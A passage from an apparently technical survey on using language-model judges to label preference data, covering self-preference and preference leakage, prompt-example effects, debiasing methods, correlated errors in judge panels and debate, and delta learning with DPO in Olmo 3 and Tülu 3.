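Self-preference occurs when a judge rates its own answers more highly than they deserve. It is hard to isolate because researchers can't change which model wrote an answer while holding the text fixed. For example, GPT-4 gave the GPT models high scores in UltraFeedback, but their answers may have deserved them. JudgeBiasBench excludes self-preference.

One solution is to use people's choices as the standard. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) asked a judge how confident it was in each answer, then compared its average confidence in answers from its own model family with how often people preferred them. If the judge is 80% confident on average and people prefer those answers 65% of the time, it overrates them by 15 points. This test allows for real differences in quality, as long as the human labels are sound. The paper measured position and length biases in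 the same way, and used the errors to correct the judge.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student model that was trained on data from a language model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this effect preference leakage, in their paper of the same name. The student picks up traits that the judge rates highly, so it gets a higher score than an unrelated but equally capable judge would give.

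In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They then compared the resulting models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the three original models as judges.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge than with the other student's teacher. For each student, the calculation starts with the win rate under its own teacher, subtracts the student's average win rate under the two judges, and divides the result by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other. The average is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. A difference in quality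 between the students can't explain why each wins more often under its own teacher, because both judges compare the same answers.

With Mistral as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students had similar scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same pairs. A score of 23.6% would result if each student won about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

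Leakage isn't equally strong for every pair of models, and both of the large scores involve Gemini. Gemini may have been the only judge that strongly favoured its own student, since one such judge is enough to make a pair's score positive. Or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each rates the other's student as highly as its own.

The effect weakened as the judge and the data source became less closely related. The tests used Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the two sides.

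| Relation between judge and source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores come from students that imitated their teacher's answers. Training on preference labels causes less leakage. In another test, the students first learned from human-written text and then wrote pairs of answers. GPT-4o or Gemini labelled each pair, and the students trained on the labels with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. From a label, the student learns only which of its own answers the teacher preferred, whereas a full answer contains the teacher's habits. UltraFeedback-style data lies in between, because a student that trains with DPO on answers from the judge's model family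 receives both labels and full answers.

Judges seem to favour their own students' answers without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own student's answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. The answers do contain recognisable traces of the teacher, since BERT, a much smaller language model trained for the purpose, identified which of the three students had written each answer with 82.4% accuracy. Much of the leakage appears to pass through style and formatting. Rewriting the answers to remove traces of style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing traces of formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

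Bias in AI labels is harder to detect when a developer uses related models for labelling and evaluation. Suppose a judge model rates answers higher when they end with a short summary. It labels those answers as chosen, and DPO trains the model to write more summaries. If a related judge then compares the model before and after training, the new version wins more often, even where both versions give the same information. A real improvement would also raise the win rate, so the developer can't tell from the result how much of the gain comes from the judges' shared bias.

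Using human evaluators or tasks with checkable answers avoids the problem. A judge from an unrelated model family also helps. If the gain is 12 points with the judge that supplied the labels and 7 with an unrelated one, the 5-point difference may come from preferences the trained model shares with the first judge. This is only a rough estimate, because the two judges may differ in skill or share some preferences.

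Changing the judge's prompt is less promising. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on output from GPT-4 or a related model. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points with the original prompt, 18.3 with a modified prompt, 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning and 18.7 when another model paraphrased the answers. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

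### Examples in the judge's prompt

Developers often include a few worked examples in the judge's prompt, and the verdicts in those examples can influence the judge's own verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which judged whether an answer to a question about a video matched a reference answer. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers the judge accepted.

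| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Two yes, two no (first set) | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| Two yes, two no (second set) | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| *Human verdict on the same answers* | 56.5 | 63.5 |

Examples with mostly positive verdicts made the judge far too lenient, while examples with mostly negative ones had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so positive examples strengthen that tendency and negative ones only cancel it. They didn't record the judge's probabilities, which would have let them check this. The result also comes from a single set of mostly positive examples, which had a different mix of question types from the other sets.

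Leniency that affects every answer equally doesn't change their order, but it can still damage preference data. With yes-or-no verdicts, a pair is useful only if the judge accepts one answer and rejects the other. If its verdicts on the two answers were independent, an acceptance rate of 56.5% would leave about 51% of pairs tied, and a rate of 86% would leave 76% tied. The equivalent mistake in pairwise comparison would be using a set of examples in which the first answer usually wins. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this, but balancing the examples takes no extra effort. They advise averaging results over several sets of examples, since the choice of set changed their scores by up to 18 points.

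### Correcting several biases at once

Prompts that reduce one bias don't reliably make a judge better overall. Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and a verdict with the answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.5% to 71.0% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 58.0% to 69.5%. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 66.5% to 53.5%. A developer would need to test such a prompt on the judge and the kind of data they plan to use.

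*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* presents CaLLM, a method that recalibrates the judge's confidence without changing the judge or its prompt. In the main experiments, the model that acts as the judge also converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers, and the researchers take the difference between the two lists. A program then searches human-labelled pairs for groups in which the judge's confidence is consistently too high or too low, and corrects it. Researchers don't have to name the biases in advance, although doing so reduced the errors further.

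The researchers tested CaLLM with a 30-billion-parameter judge on five datasets of between 709 and 73,900 pairs. It reduced error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favouring the judge's own model family. The best of the other methods, which included swapping the order and controlling for length, reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. The gains were largest on the largest datasets, so the method depends on having many human labels. It also moves the judge's choices towards people's, which doesn't always remove a bias. On data like ResearchQA, where people favoured length more than the judges did, it could make a judge favour long answers more.

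Developers can also train a judge on counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write flawed answers that displayed a particular feature, such as an impressive reference, and trained judges to prefer the original good answers. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's overall flip rate from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without the counterexamples lowered it only to 20.7%. However, the judge trained without counterexamples scored 3.7 points higher on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness.

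The trained judge may have overcorrected. It was right on 77.4% of the edited pairs but only 72.1% of the originals. In the counterexamples and most of the edited pairs, the worse answer had the suspicious feature, such as a confident tone or a reference, so the judge could have learned to treat these features as signs of a bad answer. To rule this out, researchers would have to add the same features to the better answer and check that the judge still chose it.

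A developer who can inspect the judge's activations may be able to bypass its biased verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from those activations. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human label 45.6% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The probe matched it 84.6% of the time. But always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on this set, so much of the probe's advantage could have come from length. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

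They also used a similar probe to label preference pairs. A model of 1.5 billion parameters trained with DPO on a judge's LLMBar verdicts scored 46.3% on held-out human preferences. It scored 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the probe's labels improved on the judge's by an average of only 1.6 points. The LLMBar result is an extreme case, because LLMBar's designers chose pairs in which appearances mislead, and both the training and test pairs had this property. Across eight benchmarks, the probe helped most where length alone predicted the human label well, and hardly at all where it didn't.

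## Combining several judges

Because one judge's bias affects every label it gives, developers sometimes combine the verdicts of several judges. This improves the labels only if the judges make different mistakes, but language models make many of the same ones.

### Rules for combining verdicts

In a majority vote, each judge picks an answer, and the one with the most votes becomes the chosen answer. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the judges. But every vote counts equally, no matter how slight the judge's preference is or how bad the judge is.

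Averaging the judges' scores keeps the size of each preference. Suppose two judges prefer answer A to answer B, scoring them 5 to 4 and 4 to 3, while a third prefers B by 5 to 1. A wins the vote by two to one, but B has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.3. As with criteria, the judge whose scores vary most has the most influence unless the developer rescales the scores.

A developer who knows how accurate each judge is can give the better ones more weight. For independent judges choosing between two answers, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the first outweighs two of the second but not three.

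The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each judge's accuracy without needing pairs with known answers. It first treats the majority verdicts as correct and counts how often each judge disagrees with them. It then re-estimates the correct verdicts, giving more weight to the judges that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. The method assumes that judges err independently of one another, given the correct verdict. If several judges share a bias, the method may overestimate their accuracy because they agree with one another.

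### The argument for panels

The case for using a panel has three steps:

1. Every judge makes mistakes.
2. Different judges make mistakes on different pairs.
3. Therefore, when one judge is wrong, the others will usually outvote it.

Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of pairs (0.7³), and exactly two are right on 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right on 78.4%. With five such judges the majority is right on 83.7%, and with nine, 90.1%.

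The second premise is the doubtful one. Let c be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by the effective number. By the formula, five judges whose errors have a correlation c of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/c, or about 1.7 here.

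How much a panel improves accuracy depends on how often its judges make the same errors. In one simple case, the five judges are each right 70% of the time, act as copies of a single judge on 60% of pairs and decide independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.6. Their majority is right 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 83.7%, or 75.5%, of the time. This is 5.5 points better than one judge, compared with 13.7 points if all the errors were independent.

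### How often judges share mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, and many judges favor long or heavily formatted answers, so their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for such correlation in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

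Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Choosing the most accurate judges for a panel therefore also tends to select judges with similar errors.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. That rate matters more for preference pairs, which have only one wrong choice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it with nine judges from seven model families on four tests. Three cover language inference, such as whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and use the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The fourth uses preference pairs from RewardBench. The last column comes from a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns.

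| Test | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The average error correlation was 0.33 to 0.39 on the inference tests and 0.44 on RewardBench, so nine judges gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Items that are hard for every judge would produce some correlation by themselves, but on MNLI, differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel and the simulation.

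Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On MNLI, the correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Two better voting rules, Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four tests.

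Comparing the panel with the best single judge somewhat understates the panel's value, because a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel. A developer without labelled data can therefore do better by using a panel than by picking one judge at random.

Other studies also found that combining judges gave little or no gain over the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models, the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared eight judges with people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, with A, B or a tie as the possible verdicts. The majority verdict matched people's preferences 47.9% and 50.4% of the time in two conditions, compared with 48.1% and 50.3% for the best single judge.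 An eight-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences did better than either, at 50.5% and 55.8%.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that a panel of 32 judges was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent ones on Kohli's three inference tests. They improved smaller panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing up to two of them with judges whose errors were less similar. This raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points, although the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new data may be smaller.

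### Panels in practice

The best-known evidence for panels predates these measurements. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three fairly small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models judged whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the researchers compared the models' verdicts with people's. The table shows agreement as Cohen's κ.

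| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but most of its lead came from the individual judges. On the first two datasets, each small model beat GPT-4 by itself, and the panel improved on the best of them by at most 0.014 in κ. GPT-4's prompt was also unsuitable, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its κ on Natural Questions to 0.725.

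The panel had a clearer advantage in treating models evenly. On harder questions from HotpotQA, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy scores each judge gave various models with the scores people gave them. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. A panel can thus dilute one judge's preference for models from its own family, since the other members have less reason to share it.

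Preference data requires a judge to choose between answers, often without a reference. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024) compared a single judge, a jury and a debate. They tested all 57 possible juries of two to six members, drawn from six models, on three sets of human-labelled comparisons. The best jury beat the best single judge on FairEval (κ of 0.428 against 0.389) and MT-Bench (0.429 against 0.410) but lost on PandaLM (0.673 against 0.688).

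A different jury won on each dataset, and the winners didn't transfer well. The jury that did best on FairEval, which has only 80 examples, scored 0.604 on PandaLM and 0.395 on MT-Bench, both below GPT-4o alone. With 57 juries to choose from, some of each winner's advantage was probably luck. The researchers considered GPT-4o alone the most consistent option across the datasets.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues also measured how often a panel's verdict changed when two answers swapped places. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B reduced the rate from 7.2% for its best member to 6.7% on easy pairs, and from 25.0% to 24.5% on hard ones. A panel of three weaker models reduced it from 13.3% to 11.6% on easy pairs and from 41.5% to 40.0% on hard ones. Both panels helped proportionally less on hard pairs, where the answers are similar in quality and a developer would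 most want a second opinion.

### Modelling the causes that judges share

Majority voting fails when the judges agree for the wrong reason. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate agreement about quality from agreement caused by shared biases, which they call confounders. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect every judge's score for every answer and calculate how the scores vary together.
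2. Divide this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that influence many judges at once.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as shared biases.
4. Weight the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality factor.

A second version, for preferences and other discrete verdicts, sorts the judges into three groups that have no direct links with one another. It uses how the groups' scores vary together to estimate what scores to expect when an answer is good or bad and when a bias is present or absent. It then calculates the probability that each answer is good.

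Neither version needs human labels, but both rely on the assumption in the third step. If length influenced the judges more than quality did, the method could treat length as quality and strengthen the bias. When this seems likely, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of human-rated answers.

CARE was tested with 11 to 20 judges, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy on five preference datasets. The task is to pick the better answer in "PKU-Better" and the safer one in "PKU-Safer".

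| Method | Chatbot Arena | PKU-Better | PKU-Safer | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| Mean score | 55.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Dawid–Skene | 54.6 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| CARE, continuous version | 58.0 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| CARE, discrete version | 56.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The discrete version beat majority voting and averaging on all five datasets, but the continuous version did worse than majority voting on three. Dawid–Skene did about 15 points worse than majority voting on the two PKU datasets, as one would expect if it counted shared bias as accuracy.

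CARE's largest reported improvement was on UltraFeedback, where it cut the average error in the scores by 26.8% compared with majority voting, from 0.851 to 0.623. Averaging the judges' scores gave an error of 0.686, so CARE improved on that by only 9%. UltraFeedback's own scores came from GPT-4, so if they were the reference, this result measures agreement with another language model rather than with people.

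The hidden factors can also show what the judges have in common. On a set of peer reviews, one of the bias factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. Zhao and colleagues also used a dataset in which other researchers had added fake citations to answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the citations moved the combined scores by an average of 0.233 points with CARE and 0.325 with a plain mean.

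These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's finding that better voting rules hardly help, but Kohli didn't test CARE and used strong judges of similar accuracy, which leaves little to gain from changing their weights. CARE's judges probably varied more in quality. Zhao and colleagues compared CARE with other ways of combining the same small judges, so their results don't show that CARE beats one much stronger judge.

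### Debate between judges

Debate lets a judge that detects a false date point it out to the other judges, which might outvote it if they voted without sharing arguments. In ChatEval (2023), several copies of a language model take on roles such as critic, psychologist and member of the public. Each copy receives the others' arguments over one or more rounds, then gives a final score or vote. The developer doesn't need to know how accurate the judges are, but has to choose the roles, speaking order and number of rounds.

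The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that the verdicts of ChatEval, in which several models debate, correlate 10% to 16% better with human judgements than those of a single judge. But debate can spread confident mistakes as well as corrections. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) cites earlier work in which eloquent but wrong arguments won and extra rounds entrenched early errors.

When Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval with Qwen3-4B, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. With Qwen3-30B, it rose from 18.0% to 26.1% on easy pairs but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard ones. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the way the judges exchanged arguments didn't make debate better than a single judge. In *SLMJury*, every debate scored 0.69% to 3.29% below its strongest member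 working alone.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three agents built on one model debate whether a text supported a claim. Compared with a single agent, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher to 4.4 points lower across six datasets. Two differences were reliable gains, one was a reliable loss, and three were inconclusive. The single agent used a different variant of the model, so the debate may not have caused these differences. Ji argues that such a panel is limited because agents with the same model and evidence can change their threshold for accepting a claim without learning anything new about it. Giving one judge a search tool might therefore help more than adding two judges to debate with it.

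### What to do when judges disagree

A split vote also gives developers useful information about the pair. Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items and was right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest.

The simplest way to combine judges is to drop pairs on which they disagree. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies a strict version to database code, accepting a program only if every judge approves it. Developers can also use a single judge and drop pairs on which its own verdicts conflict. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) had a judge compare 382 pairs in both orders and kept the 307 on which its verdicts matched. A small model trained on 89 of these pairs won 18 of 24 test comparisons with its earlier version, lost two and tied four. The comparison doesn't show whether dropping the other pairs helped.

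Dropping pairs on which the judges disagree removes many errors, but the errors that remain are those the judges share. If Kohli's nine judges had made independent errors, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, but they were wrong on 9.1%. The filter also removes many pairs whose answers are close in quality, so the model trains on fewer fine distinctions.

A developer can instead keep every pair and give split votes less influence. If four of five judges prefer answer A, a reward model can learn to give A a probability of 0.8. With d as the difference between the scores of A and B, the penalty becomes

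−0.8 × log sigmoid(d) − 0.2 × log sigmoid(−d).

The loss is lowest when d is log 4, or about 1.39, so training stops widening the gap there. But counting votes overstates certainty when the judges' errors are correlated. A unanimous vote would get a probability of 1, although Kohli's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Checking a sample against human labels would give a more realistic probability for each vote split.

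Sending split votes to people catches more errors but costs more. On MNLI, people would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items, and these included about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. At $1.30 a label, this would add an average of about 89 cents per item. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so ordinary data might produce fewer split votes.

A second judge is cheaper but may repeat the first judge's mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even chat models and a different kind of judge tended to make errors on the same cases, so passing difficult cases from one to the other helped little.

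People can disagree without either being mistaken, for example about which of two poems is better, and a developer who wants to represent both preferences should keep the split instead of resolving it. However, a panel's votes are a poor substitute for asking people. In Kohli's MNLI test, the rank correlation between how much the judges disagreed and how much people did was only 0.30. Li, Yu and Li found that the votes of their 32 judges reproduced the distribution of labels from 100 people about as accurately as two to four randomly chosen people would have.

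### A panel or one stronger judge?

At 2024 prices, the three-model panel of Verga and colleagues cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, seven to eight times as much. Each member of the panel cost less than the full panel, and one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, did nearly as well as the panel when used alone.

Improving one judge's prompt can be a better use of money than adding more judges. Soumik tested judges with a combination of a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders. In that setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.001 per pair and Claude Sonnet 4 about $0.015, although Gemini agreed with people slightly more often. For 64,000 pairs, that comes to about $64 with Gemini and $960 with Claude. A panel of five judges at Gemini's price would cost $320, and if the judges were as correlated as Kohli's, the panel would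 be worth about two independent judges.

For questions with a correct answer, a stronger judge can improve accuracy more than a panel of weaker ones could. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B were each right on about two thirds of JudgeBench pairs. Even if their errors were fully independent, a majority vote among the three would be right only about 73% of the time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 96.4%.

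All these experiments assess a panel's verdicts, but more accurate verdicts don't always produce a better model. To measure the benefit for training, researchers would have to label the same pairs with a panel and with its best member, then train one model on each set. Many developers still use a single judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes preference data scored by gpt-oss-120b alone. Its developers removed pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This filter takes almost no computation and limits length bias, which a second judge might well have shared.

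## What the labels teach the trained model

More accurate labels improve the trained model less than one might expect. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had five language models each judge preference data for 10,000 prompts, then trained a model on each set of labels. The five trained models had average benchmark scores between 56.6 and 57.3, a range small enough that chance could explain it. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated a DPO run with five random seeds, the average score on their own benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With that much variation, the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by about 0.7 points even if every judge were equally good.

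A scorer that does better in tests can produce worse training data. Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 83.9% on RewardBench 2, against 74.4% for the Qwen3-235B judge in ActiveUltraFeedback. But when Melikidze and colleagues used Skywork's scores as labels in early experiments, the trained models got significantly worse. The paper gives no figures or explanation, so it's hard to know how far this generalises. Which two answers go into a pair seems to matter much more than which judge scores them.

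### A newer judge and stronger answers in Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe trying to update the preference data from their previous model, OLMo 2. They replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and put newer models in the answer pool. The table shows how a seven-billion-parameter model scored after DPO on each version of the data. The last column averages the eight benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2.

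| Preference data | All nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| New judge and pool | 55.4 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Large model over small model, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
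| Judged and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 61.7 |

The new judge and pool left the overall average almost unchanged because a gain of 12.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 offset an average loss of 1.7 points on the other eight benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the models in the new pool were too good. If nearly every model writes a strong answer, the chosen and rejected answers barely differ.

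They fixed this by making the rejected answers worse. They included answers from weak models in every set the judge scored, and they rejected the lowest-scoring answer. Together, these changes raised the average by 2.0 points. Zephyr's developers had instead drawn the rejected answer at random.

The sixth row of the table uses no judge. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and the result matched the improved judge pipeline. Combining both sources did better still, but over two thirds of the gain over the large–small pairs alone came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

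Training on the large–small pairs gave a higher score on maths problems (79.1 against 72.6 on MATH), while training on the judged pairs gave a higher score on IFEval (82.3 against 78.6). The model had scored 83.2 on IFEval before DPO, so the large–small pairs made it worse at following exact constraints. This may be because the larger model's answer is labelled as better even when it breaks a word limit that the smaller model's answer meets.

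The final dataset for the seven-billion-parameter chat model has about 260,000 prompts. It includes conversations with several turns, in which the two versions differ only in the last reply. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped rising at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, but scores on the AIME maths competition kept improving with more data. The developers therefore tuned the amount of data along with the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

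Benchmark scores right after DPO can also be a poor guide to the finished model. The length filter lowered maths scores at that stage, but the seven-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports a similar reversal one stage earlier, in which the lower-scoring of two starting models was much better than the other after DPO.

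### The delta learning hypothesis

The large–small method comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that the quality gap between two answers can improve a model even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes. More precisely, the hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs for which:

- the chosen answer is better than the rejected one but no better than the model's own answers, so imitating it does not help;
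- DPO on the pair nevertheless improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

The training rules make this plausible. Let g(y) be the change to the model's weights that most quickly makes answer y more probable. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction g(chosen), so the model picks up the answer's faults along with its strengths. DPO moves them in the direction

β × sigmoid(−d) × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)],

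where d is the difference between the two DPO scores. If both answers contain the same mistake, the push towards it and the push away from it roughly cancel. Most of what remains comes from the differences between the answers.

A Tülu 3 model with eight billion parameters scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. Geng and Lambert report that fine-tuning it on answers from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 75.7%, lowered its score to 70.3%. Using DPO to train the original model to prefer those same answers to ones from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 44.4%, raised its score to 81.5%.

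Geng and colleagues found the same pattern with UltraFeedback. They removed all answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The smaller model's average over eight benchmarks fell from 57.8 to 54.0 when it was trained to imitate the chosen answers, but rose to 59.0 when it was trained with DPO instead. The larger model's average fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with imitation and rose to 64.5 with DPO.

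A more controlled experiment used the number of bold headings in an answer as the measure of its quality. The three-billion-parameter model wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

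No chosen answer in the training data had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a danger, because DPO taught the model that more headings are better without teaching it how many are enough. If chosen answers are usually a little longer or more confident than rejected ones, DPO could exaggerate those differences too.

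The evidence is weaker when the answers differ in general quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own answers to those of the three-billion-parameter Llama. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, a gain that could be mostly chance. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2 instead. The 1.1-point difference between the two results is better evidence than the gain.

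They then applied the method to the roughly 271,000 prompts in Tülu 3's preference data. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen2.5-1.5B the rejected ones. The trained model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's developers had used answers from 70-billion-parameter models and labels from GPT-4o. The simpler method avoided about $10,000 in labelling costs and used about 6% as much computation to write the answers.

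Absolute quality still matters under this hypothesis. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen answer must not be much worse than the model's own, and that the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters most above this threshold. Some of the chosen answers in He and colleagues' low-scoring pairs may have been below the threshold, which could explain why those pairs worked so much worse.

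Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. They show that two weak teachers can each give misleading guidance while the difference between them still points in a useful direction with high probability. The proof shows that the idea is coherent, but a language model can learn the wrong thing from the difference in many more ways.

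In a test on Olmo 3's reasoning model, training it to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while using DPO to train it to prefer those answers to Qwen3-0.6B's raised the average to 72.9. This shows that a model can learn from comparing answers even when imitating the better ones no longer helps. But DPO didn't take the model beyond the source of the preferred answers, since Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2.

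### How to choose pairs with a wide gap

A fixed pair of models guarantees a gap on average but not for every prompt. A developer with 30 answers to each prompt could have a judge score them all and pair the best with the worst, but this takes 30 assessments per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues propose two methods that look for pairs like these with only two assessments per prompt.

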